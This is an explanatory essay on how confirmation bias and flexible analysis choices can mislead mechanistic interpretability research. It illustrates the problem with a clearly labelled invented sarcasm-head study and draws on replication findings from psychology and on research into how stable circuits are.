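# Confirmation Bias and Researcher Degrees of Freedom in Interpretability Research

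## How an interpretability study works and where the researcher's judgment enters

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, translation programs and image recognizers. Engineers design the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the network's outputs fit the data. They don't write the resulting program, and training doesn't produce an explanation of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, look for the internal computations behind a behavior, hoping to predict, control and check AI systems.

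These explanations depend on human judgment at almost every step. A researcher decides which network to study, what text to give it, which parts to examine and which examples to show, and often decides whether the explanation is right. Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices a researcher makes in collecting and analyzing data, each of which can change the result. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence that fits what one already believes. Both ideas come from psychology and statistics, where they help explain why many published findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies.

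### What researchers look at inside a model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. A stack of layers updates these lists in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, the tokens' places in the sequence. For example, at the word "it", a head may move in information from the noun that "it" refers to. Each layer also contains neurons, units that help transform the information at each position separately. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that any of these parts produces for a given input.

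Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons hard to use as units of explanation. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they take to represent a concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose carries out a particular behavior.

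A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a concept from activations, for instance whether a sentence is a question. If it succeeds, the information is present, though the network may make no use of it. Activation patching is a way to test for use: the researcher replaces an activation from one run with that from another and watches the output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, give the example of two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one component's activation from the Italy run into the France run moves the answer from Paris toward Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. It need not carry the fact that the answer is a city, since both runs share that. The effect of a patch is a subtraction:

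effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

Here M is a score that the researcher picks, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer to another.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it generates text, to shift its behavior in a particular way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for reducing flattery. The researcher writes pairs of frank and flattering statements, records the model's activations on each statement, averages the differences within each pair, and adds that average to the activations at one layer.

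### An invented study: the sarcasm head

The following study and its results are invented. A researcher is studying GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that many interpretability researchers have used because it is small and open. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The researcher suspects that one head detects sarcasm and tries to find it using sentence pairs such as "Oh great, another meeting. I feel so" and "Oh great, another holiday. I feel so". The researcher makes roughly these choices, in this order, before publishing a figure.

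| | The researcher's choice | What a paper usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Counts a sentence as sarcastic if it praises something unpleasant | Other definitions of sarcasm that the researcher considered |
| 2. Model | Uses one released copy of GPT-2 small | Attempts on other models, if there were any |
| 3. Prompts | Writes 50 sarcastic sentences, each with a sincere twin | Early prompts that "did not work" |
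| 4. Parts | Examines heads rather than neurons or SAE latents | A first look at neurons that led nowhere |
| 5. Position | Patches each head at the last token | Results at other positions |
| 6. Score | Measures how far the model prefers a gloomy next word ("tired") to a cheerful one ("excited") | Other scores and word pairs |
| 7. Replacement | Patches in the activation from the sincere twin | Results with zero or an average activation instead |
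| 8. Search | Tests all 144 heads and pursues the one with the largest effect, head 4 in layer 8 | How often the search ran, and how close the runners-up came |
| 9. Meaning | Reads the 20 sentences that produce the largest output from the head, and sees sarcasm in them | Other labels that fit the same sentences |
| 10. Exceptions | Sets aside a few plain complaints among the 20 as noise | The complaints, and the reason for ignoring them |
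| 11. Follow-up | Devises further tests, revises the explanation, and stops when satisfied | The rounds that failed, and the reason for stopping |
| 12. Figure | Shows four clear examples | How many examples the researcher read to find four |
| 13. Story | Opens the paper with the hypothesis that head 4 in layer 8 detects sarcasm | That this hypothesis took shape after the search |

The right-hand column is a rough guide, since practice varies from paper to paper, but it agrees with what people in the field report. Sharkey and colleagues describe much the same sequence for circuit studies. Once researchers have isolated the relevant components, they use intuition to guess what each one does, design custom experiments, and repeat these steps several times until the explanation satisfies them. Sharkey and colleagues add that papers rarely describe this process and present only the final description,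 although they name two accounts that do describe it. Barez and colleagues find that published work often reports carefully selected examples and may omit negative results, failures and any figure for how much of the behavior the explanation covers. On the second row, *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how networks change during training, notes that most circuit analyses examine a single model, often at a single training checkpoint.

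A careful reader probably could not work out the missing column, judging by *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). That paper studies explanations that tell a rejected applicant what change would have won the loan, rather than explanations of a model's internals, but its result applies here too. Even when outsiders can reproduce a stated procedure, that does not show them whether the author followed it faithfully or passed over other explanations. If the sarcasm researcher published all the final code, anyone could reproduce every number, but the dropped prompts would still be missing.

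### Bias, flexibility and faulty instruments

The choices in the middle column are all legitimate. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn made the term "researcher degrees of freedom" widely known in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), which builds its argument on choices like these. They looked through about 30 psychology articles and found different rules for excluding reaction times that were too fast to be genuine. Some articles cut the fastest 2.5 percent, and others cut everything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these cutoffs was wrong, so a researcher could justify whichever one gave the hoped-for result. A researcher has the same freedom when choosing the token position in the sarcasm study. The last token is a sensible place to patch, and so is the word where the two sentences differ, "meeting" in one and "holiday" in the other.

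Simmons and colleagues attribute the problem to uncertainty about the best choice and the desire for a positive result. Confirmation bias acts on that uncertainty. Psychologists usually use the term, as Nickerson (1998) explains in *Confirmation Bias*, to mean seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to one's beliefs, expectations or "a hypothesis in hand". The sarcasm researcher, reading 20 sentences with sarcasm in mind, scrutinizes the plain complaints that break the pattern and finds a reason to drop them, but does not scrutinize the sentences that fit.

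Flexibility and bias usually occur together, but either can mislead on its own. A researcher with no stake in the answer will overstate the effect if they try ten positions and report the best one. Bias can still lead a researcher to misread the 20 sentences, even if they fixed every step in advance.

Flexibility also does its damage when the researcher runs only one analysis, which many people find hard to accept. The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why by distinguishing four ways to test a hypothesis on data *y*:

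- *T(y)*: there is only one possible test.
- *T(y; φ)*: many tests are possible, and the researcher picks one, φ, before seeing the data.
- *T(y; φ(y))*: the researcher runs one test, but the data influenced which one.
- *T(y; φ_best(y))*: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best. This is what people usually mean by "fishing".

Forking paths are the case *T(y; φ(y))*. Suppose the sarcasm researcher glances at the activations, sees that the sarcastic and sincere sentences differ most at the last token, and runs a single patching test there. If they had differed most at the word where the sentences diverge, the researcher would have tested there instead, with an equally good reason. The researcher can truthfully report running one test, but a difference could have arisen by chance at many positions, and the researcher would have tested wherever it appeared. Gelman and Loken came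 to regret the word "fishing" because it suggests conscious cheating, which lets honest researchers conclude that the problem is not theirs. A later version of their essay, *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), asks whether a researcher would have made the same decisions with a different data set. They add that the problem matters less where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Patching the same sentence twice in the same way gives practically the same number, so interpretability measurements are precise, but fifty hand-written sentences are not a big sample.

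The practice in the last row of the table is called HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known. The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term in *HARKing* (1998) and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if it had come before them. *The Costs of HARKing* illustrates the practice with a Texan who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and claims to be a good shot. Getting a hypothesis from data is ordinary exploratory work, but presenting it as a prediction does harm because readers give a successful prediction more credit than a description fitted afterwards. Preregistration, a dated record of the prediction, lets readers tell the two apart.

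Fraud is a separate matter. Advice on choosing token positions would not help if the sarcasm researcher had made up the patching scores. Simmons and colleagues assume that the vast majority of researchers strive for honesty, and they say that their remedy, fuller disclosure, does nothing against willful deception.

Faulty tools are also a separate problem from the researcher's expectations and choices, because they give wrong answers no matter who uses them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that some attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an output, produced scores that did not depend on the model under study. Even a researcher with no expectations and a fully fixed plan would get a worthless picture from such a tool. The remedy is to test the tool, for example on a network whose workings are already known. In practice the problems overlap,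 because a researcher who expects a certain result can find support for it in plausible pictures that a tool produces regardless of the model. According to the 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, one of the field's key challenges is to distinguish explanations that reflect a model's computation from narratives that people impose on it.

### Why the field is exposed

Interpretability researchers seldom have a right answer to check against, except when they set the weights of a small network by hand, or compile a known program into one, and then see whether a method recovers what they put in. No one designed head 4 of layer 8, so the researcher can only test whether the sarcasm hypothesis makes good predictions about what the network does, which is how Sharkey and colleagues define validation. They call it regrettably common in the field to treat hypotheses as conclusions, and say that faithful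 explanations are often hard to distinguish from merely plausible ones. Their evidence includes interpretations that failed basic sanity checks, convincing ones that later proved false, and cases in which different methods gave different accounts of the same phenomenon. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that branch of statistics, reports that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable.

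Even careful work can produce an incomplete explanation. Barez and colleagues describe three studies of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a framework that covers both. These were toy networks, and their task had an exact mathematical description, which sarcasm in GPT-2 small does not have.

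Experiments are also easy to repeat. Patching all 144 heads for one pair of sentences takes 144 runs of a small model, and gradient-based shortcuts estimate the effect of every connection at once from two forward runs and one backward pass. Large models need more compute, but with a small one the researcher can try a new token position or a fresh set of prompts with little effort and no participants to recruit. This also helps anyone who wants to check the result. However, Sharkey and colleagues attribute the field's record of inadequate testing to the large amount of time and mental effort that thorough validation takes. A researcher can therefore produce a promising result far more easily than seriously try to refute it.

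In a typical circuit study, the same researchers form the hypothesis, design the experiments that might refute it, and decide when they have tested it enough. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers tend to demonstrate how understandable an explanation is and pay less attention to whether it matches the mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. In the invented study, the sentence pairs contrast a meeting with a holiday, so a head that responds to unpleasant events rather than sarcasm would pass the patching test as well as a sarcasm detector would. Testing the head on complaints without sarcasm would distinguish the two explanations, and anyone could write fifty of them in an hour. But the researcher already saw a few such complaints at step 10 and treated them as noise.

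## What psychology and neuroscience found when they checked their own results

Since about 2011, researchers in psychology and neighboring fields have measured how often published findings hold up when checked. They have analyzed random numbers to see how easily false results appear, repeated old experiments on new participants, and given one dataset to many analysts. Their work is a useful guide to how choices like those in the sarcasm study can affect a finding, although some of the results apply to neural networks better than others.

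### Four ordinary choices

Most of this work concerns significance tests, which produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05, so a researcher who plans one test and runs it on an effect that doesn't exist will get a false positive 5 percent of the time.

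Simmons and colleagues simulated how that rate changes when a researcher leaves some ordinary choices open. They drew random numbers for two groups of 20 imaginary participants from the same distribution, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. They analyzed each sample in several defensible ways and counted a false positive if at least one analysis was significant. The table gives the results from 15,000 samples and pairs each choice with a comparable one from the sarcasm study.

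| Choice left open | False positives | Comparable choice in the sarcasm study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | |
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Two scores for how gloomy the next word is |
| Ten more participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | More sentence pairs if the first 50 show little |
| Adjusting for gender, or letting the effect differ by gender | 11.7% | Adjusting for sentence length |
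| Three conditions, with freedom to drop one | 12.6% | Three kinds of sarcasm, with freedom to drop one |
| All four | 60.7% | |

The last figure is so high because the options multiply. Three ways to score the outcome, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four comparisons between conditions allow as many as 72 analyses of a single experiment. A stricter threshold lowers the rate but doesn't solve the problem. With a cutoff of .01, which should produce false positives 1 percent of the time, the four choices together produce them 21.5 percent of the time.

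Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment that produced an impossible result. In their first write-up, 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental that came free with Windows 7, then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = .040). The data were real, the statistics were legitimate, and the write-up met the reporting standards of the time.

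In the full account, 34 students took part, and some heard a third song that the first write-up left out. The students also answered ten other questions, on subjects from their political orientation to the square root of 100. The researchers looked at the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was smaller and far from significant (p = .33). A reader of the first version could not have known to ask about the third song, just as a reader of the sarcasm paper could not have known to ask about the prompts that "did not work".

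### A hypothesis fixed in advance may not fix the test

The song experiment involved many analyses, but forking paths can mislead researchers in a similar way even when they run only one. Gelman and Loken illustrate this with an invented study of how Democrats and Republicans do on a short math test. The researcher predicts that Democrats will do better when the problems are about health care, and Republicans when they are about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, the researcher can say that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would fit the prediction. The researcher also has to decide who counts as a Democrat on a seven-point scale, and what to do with independents. The researcher made the prediction before seeing any data, but it left open which comparison would test it.

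In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could sense where an erotic picture was about to appear on a screen. When critics accused him of searching through the data, he replied that his hypothesis came from earlier experiments and that he had not explored the data. Gelman and Loken accept this account of his motives. But they point out that his theory involved unusual arousal before such pictures, which could just as well have made the students guess worse, so a result in either direction would have supported the theory.

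The sarcasm hypothesis is loose in the same way. The researcher expected patching in the sincere sentence's activation to make the model's output more cheerful. If it had made the output gloomier, the researcher could have concluded that head 4 in layer 8 suppresses a sarcastic reading, and still written a paper about a sarcasm head.

Gelman and Loken concede that criticizing people for analyses they never ran seems unfair, but they defend it because a p-value is itself a statement about data that did not occur. Anyone who reports one has to accept questions about what they would have done with those other data. This is a good answer for psychology, but it depends on the use of p-values.

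### Repeating the studies

Simulations can show that false positives are easy to produce, but not how many published findings are wrong. To estimate that, researchers replicate studies, meaning they repeat them with new data. In the best-known attempt, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. They used the original materials when available, and designs with a good chance of detecting the original effects. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reported that 97 percent of the original studies had significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did. The average effect fell by about half, from .403 to .197 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

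A larger project, part of a program run by the US defense research agency DARPA, published its results in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields including psychology, economics and education. About half of the papers (49.3 percent) replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and had the same pattern as the original. The rate for psychology alone was almost identical. The median correlation dropped from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that goes along with variation in another, so the typical effect fell from about 6 percent of the variation to about 1 percent.

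Flexible analysis would produce this kind of shrinkage, since a researcher who picks the most favorable of several results tends to pick one that overstates the effect. Tyner and colleagues list other possible causes: small samples, unreliable measurements, and journals that mostly accept significant results. Researchers can't tell from a failed replication whether flexible analysis or one of these caused it.

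### Giving the same data to many analysts

Researchers can isolate the effect of analysts' choices by holding the data and the question fixed. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

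Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) did the same in neuroscience, giving 70 teams one set of brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analyzed the scans in the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably. None of these teams had a published finding of its own to defend, which suggests that honest differences in judgment are enough to produce conflicting answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that applies such lessons to AI, describes the study as part of a broader reassessment in neuroscience, to which a notorious brain scan of a dead salmon also contributed.

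The organizers of such projects may have picked questions that leave unusual room for disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, raised this possibility and tried to avoid it by randomly sampling 100 published studies. For each study, at least five analysts received the original data and one claim to examine. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite. These results are less alarming than the earlier projects might suggest, but all the analysts agreed with the original for only 34 of the 100 claims. They also agreed less about the size of an effect than about whether there was one, and only about a third of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published size.

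Experiments held up better than studies that only observed people. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly agreed with the original studies no more often than other analysts did. Large samples did not make a study more likely to hold up either, which qualifies Gelman and Loken's point that forking paths matter less when samples are big. In the sarcasm study, writing 5,000 sentence pairs instead of 50 would reduce the noise but would not settle which token position to patch.

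Aczel and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory and mention biases that could have made the 74 percent figure somewhat too high or too low. The analysts could see the original papers, which may have drawn them toward the same methods, but some may have wanted to find something different.

### Rerunning the published analysis

The least demanding check is to rerun a paper's original analysis on its original data and see whether the same numbers come out. The Institute for Replication, which organizes such checks, recently did this for *Psychological Science*, the journal that published the song experiment. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe 67 reports by independent teams on 64 articles from 2024 and 2025, a little under half of the eligible articles.

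| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| The raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Researchers make many of the choices that matter while turning the raw data into the final dataset, when they clean the data, exclude participants and construct their variables. Missing files probably explain much of the difference between the two rows, since the complete raw data were available for only 46.3 percent of the articles. The lower row is therefore mainly evidence that outsiders often can't retrace these early steps, and it does not show that the results were wrong.

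The teams found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63 percent of cases. Most were minor, but in roughly a quarter of all cases an error could have affected an estimate or its interpretation. Preregistration had become common, yet 42 of the 50 preregistered articles departed from their plans, and 17 of those disclosed none of the changes.

An earlier check of the same journal gave results in a similar range. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues examined 25 articles from 2014 and 2015 that had earned a badge for sharing data. They reproduced the target numbers in 36 percent of the articles without the authors' help, and in another 24 percent with their help. The two projects used different methods, so the figures don't show whether the journal has improved.

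In the sarcasm study, the final dataset would be the 50 published sentence pairs, and the raw data would include every pair the researcher wrote and threw away.

### Was the crisis overstated?

Some of the best arguments for interpreting replication results cautiously come from the replication projects themselves. Tyner and colleagues stress that one failed replication doesn't show that the original claim was false. The second study may miss a real effect by chance, differ from the first in some way that nobody thought important, or contain its own mistakes. They also selected only positive results to repeat, which made some shrinkage in effect sizes inevitable, because some results pass a threshold partly through luck that doesn't carry over to the next study. The share of papers that replicated also depended heavily on the definition of success, ranging from 28.6 to 74.8 percent across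 the 13 definitions they applied.

López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalyzed the same data and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to reach a conclusion either way. The results were more favorable when each pair was pooled using methods that correct for bias in the original study. The pooled data ruled out "no effect" in 59.2 to 81.3 percent of pairs, depending on the method. On this evidence, most of the effects that researchers tried to replicate do exist.

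But an effect can exist and still be much smaller than first reported. López-Nicolás found that the pooled estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's. Bad luck also probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because the typical replication in the DARPA project had a better than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one. The skeptics are right that these projects don't show that half of psychology is false, but the evidence that published effects are too large, often by half or more, is much stronger.

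There is also no agreed rate at which findings should replicate. Tyner and colleagues note that a field looking for new ideas should expect many false leads, and they see the problem as overconfidence in published claims. Interpretability is such a field, and a paper that wrongly says an attention head detects sarcasm does little harm if it presented the claim as a guess.

### Where the comparison with interpretability breaks down

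Interpretability experiments are easy to repeat. Researchers can run them on exact copies of a network and record every activation, whereas people are never in exactly the same state twice. In the DARPA project, the median original study had 206 participants. The sarcasm researcher could write that many new sentence pairs in a few days and test them in minutes, so a lack of fresh data is rarely a good reason not to repeat an experiment.

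Economists increasingly publish the data and code behind their results, but Bishop (2026) warns in *Trust in data* that an analysis can reproduce perfectly and still be unjustified, because the data were flawed or the method did not suit the question. Tyner and colleagues point out that even with new data, a replication can share the original study's confound, an unnoticed factor that produces the result in both. For example, 200 new sentence pairs built like the first 50 would still not separate sarcasm from unpleasantness.

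Cheap, fast experiments also make it easier to search for a favorable result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, discusses studies that run psychological experiments on AI models. Recruitment, payment and ethics review limit how many versions of an experiment researchers can try on human participants, but running another version on a model takes seconds and costs pennies. Papers often don't mention the versions that were abandoned.

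To show how much a researcher's choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number seen beforehand. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which differed in the model, the prompt and the handling of outliers, among other details, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check. These experiments tested models' behavior rather than their internals, but patching experiments on a small model are as easy to run and offer a similar number of options. A program can partly remedy this by automatically logging every run, including those with unwelcome results, which psychologists mostly cannot do.

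The comparison is weakest on statistics, because many interpretability claims involve no significance test. A claim like "Head 4 in layer 8 detects sarcasm" comes with no stated error rate that flexible choices could raise from 5 percent to 61. The choices instead affect which examples and scores the paper reports. Suppose that only one in five of the sentences that strongly activate the head is sarcastic. A researcher who reads 20 of them can still expect to find four clear examples for a figure. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) describes a similar pattern in machine learning generally, where researchers may try several ideas on a benchmark and publish the most promising one, or choose a performance measure after seeing the results.

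Gelman and Loken's reply to the charge of unfairness doesn't work as stated when there is no p-value. A reader can still ask which other sentences, scores or positions the researcher would have accepted as support, but there is no standard formula for correcting the result based on the answer. The figures from psychology therefore can't serve as estimates for interpretability. They do show that flexible choices can mislead honest people, and roughly how badly they did so in fields that measured the effect.

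For Bell and Kampman, the main limit of the analogy is that machine learning is an applied discipline. Application does provide an extra test, since steering a model with a "sarcasm direction" either makes its text more sarcastic or doesn't. But the direction may work for a reason other than the one its label suggests, for example by making the model more negative about everything.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies a deeper difference between the salmon result and interpretability research. The salmon result came from failing to correct for the number of tests, and a standard correction removes it. In a neural network, several incompatible explanations may fit the same observations equally well, for instance because several pathways could each produce the behavior alone. A larger sample or a stricter threshold will not distinguish between them. The researcher has to restrict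 what counts as an acceptable explanation, or find an intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

The same paper recommends replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and repeating the whole analysis, a control that has no real counterpart in research on people. If the search still finds a convincing sarcasm head in a network that has learned nothing, then finding one in GPT-2 small was not evidence that the model had learned to detect sarcasm.

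## Choosing the prompts, the models and the training runs

The claim that head 4 in layer 8 detects sarcasm covers every sarcastic sentence GPT-2 small could be given, and some readers will take it to cover other language models too. The evidence comes from testing 50 sentence pairs that follow one pattern on one model from one training run. A second run with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights, would have produced a different network with much the same abilities. The researcher has to generalize across prompts, models and training runs, but the 50 pairs help only with generalizing across prompts.

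### Eighteen successes out of twenty

Suppose the researcher writes 20 new sentence pairs and counts a success whenever patching head 4 in layer 8 makes the model's output clearly more cheerful. The patch succeeds on 18 pairs, or 90 percent. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from roughly 68 to 99 percent, so the patch might fail on almost a third of similar pairs.

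That interval assumes 20 independent draws from the sentences the claim covers. But suppose ten pairs begin "Oh great, another" and ten begin "Just what I needed, another". If the head responds to the word "great", the first ten will tend to succeed together. Survey statisticians handle such clusters with a simple formula:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template, and ρ measures how strongly results within a template agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With two templates of ten prompts each and a modest ρ of 0.2, the 20 prompts carry about as much information as 7 independent ones. Six successes out of seven would give an interval from 42 to nearly 100 percent.

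Writing more sentences from the same templates barely helps. With 100 pairs from the same two templates, the effective number rises from about 7 to about 9, while 20 pairs from 20 templates would count as 20. The value of ρ here is a guess, and two templates are too few to estimate it. The researcher also wrote every sentence, and no formula can correct for the kinds of sarcasm they didn't think of.

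### How much a circuit changes with the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits depend on the prompts used to find them. They used three standard tasks:

- Indirect object identification: after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John".
- Subject-verb agreement: the model should choose a verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.
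- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32.

The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt, the circuit search estimates the effect of every edge, or connection between components. It then combines the estimates across prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects.

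Those effects vary a lot from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues computed them exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. When they used edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To see what this does to the finished circuit, they used the bootstrap, a way to imitate repeating a study without collecting new data:

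1. Start with the original set of prompts.
2. Draw prompts from it at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the old one. Some prompts will appear several times, and on average a little over a third won't appear at all.
3. Run the whole circuit search on the new set.
4. Repeat until there are 100 circuits.
5. Measure the overlap between every two of them.

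The measure of overlap was the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no edges in common score 0. Two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges score 14/26, or 0.54. Méloux and colleagues also generated new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

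| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 15% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task. On that task the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model about three-quarters of the time, which inflates the error in the first two rows. For the five combinations of model and task with results in all three rows, the overlap averages 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.80 for paraphrase.

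Oddly, rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than bootstrap resampling of the original prompts did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to rewording. But fresh datasets also gave an overlap of 0.79, so the bootstrap may overstate how much a circuit would change if someone repeated the study with new prompts.

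Analysis settings could matter even more than prompts. For the greater-than task in the instruction-following Llama model, the team compared circuits from seven settings with a median circuit that represented the group. Changing both how the search combined scores across prompts and what it substituted for the normal activations cut the overlap with the median circuit to 0.086. One circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, and they shared three. Because of this difference in size, the overlap could have been at most 0.36, which is still far above 0.086. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 20 and 19 percent of inputs, so neither was clearly better by this measure.

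Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers report the mean overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In their detailed results, only one of eight combinations of model and task meets that minimum: subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, with a mean overlap of 1.00. Under the standard settings, that circuit consists of a single edge. Researchers therefore also need to report the circuit's size and error when they use a threshold like this.

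The study covers three simple tasks and mainly one family of search methods, and the exact effects come only from GPT-2 small. The Jaccard index also treats all edges as equally important, so it could obscure a small core of edges that stays stable while the rest change. There is some sign of such a core in the greater-than task. When the team varied many settings at once for that task in GPT-2 small, the 330 circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Most of these edges appeared in a minority of circuits, but one appeared in 91.5 percent and a few others in more than 80 percent.

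### Whether different circuits do different things

Some of the instability came from the search method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined EAP-IG, the refined version of EAP that Méloux and colleagues used for most of their tests. It moves the input in K small steps from an altered prompt to the normal one and records the gradient g at each step, meaning how strongly the output responds to an edge's activation a. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change that occurs during that step:

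EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + … + g_(K−1)) / K

new score = g_0(a_1 − a_0) + … + g_(K−1)(a_K − a_(K−1))

The old score gives every step equal weight, even if the activation hardly changes during some of them. When each method was run on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the new method's circuits generally overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

Even with a better score, the circuits still depended on the prompt's wording. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They also found template-dependent circuits in the other two tasks and in a model from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. They note that *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*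 (2026), which used 15 wordings of the indirect-object task, reached a similar conclusion with a different search method.

This can be consistent with the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrase, because Méloux and colleagues built each circuit from a whole set of prompts. Averaging over many prompts can give a similar result each time even if the model handles individual templates differently. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since nobody can test every template. In one of their examples, a patch taken from one prompt was meant to make plural verbs more likely, but it made singular verbs more likely on another prompt.

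Two circuits can also have different edges and still do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the words were and ran each search three times, which produced 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but the edges that seemed specialized for one group of words also helped when tested on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most word groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

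The same tests did find a difference in small transformers that the team had trained to follow two separate rules, so they can detect real specialization. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues changed word frequency in their main experiment, while Wu and colleagues changed sentence structure. The copying result therefore doesn't show that the two groups of agreement templates share a mechanism, only that low overlap isn't enough to establish that they use separate ones. If the sarcasm search picks a different head for "Just what I needed" than for "Oh great", the researcher should patch each head on both kinds of sentence before concluding that there are two sarcasm mechanisms.

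### One model and one training run

"Head 4 in layer 8" is an address in one trained network. Within a layer the numbering of heads is arbitrary, so even a retrained copy of GPT-2 small would have no particular reason to put the same function at number 4. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what could carry over instead, and proposes five ways in which parts of two models might correspond:

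- function: they do the same thing;
- position: they sit at a similar depth;
- development: they appear at a similar point in training;
- relations: they interact with other parts in similar ways;
- configuration: they occupy similar regions in the space of weights or activations.

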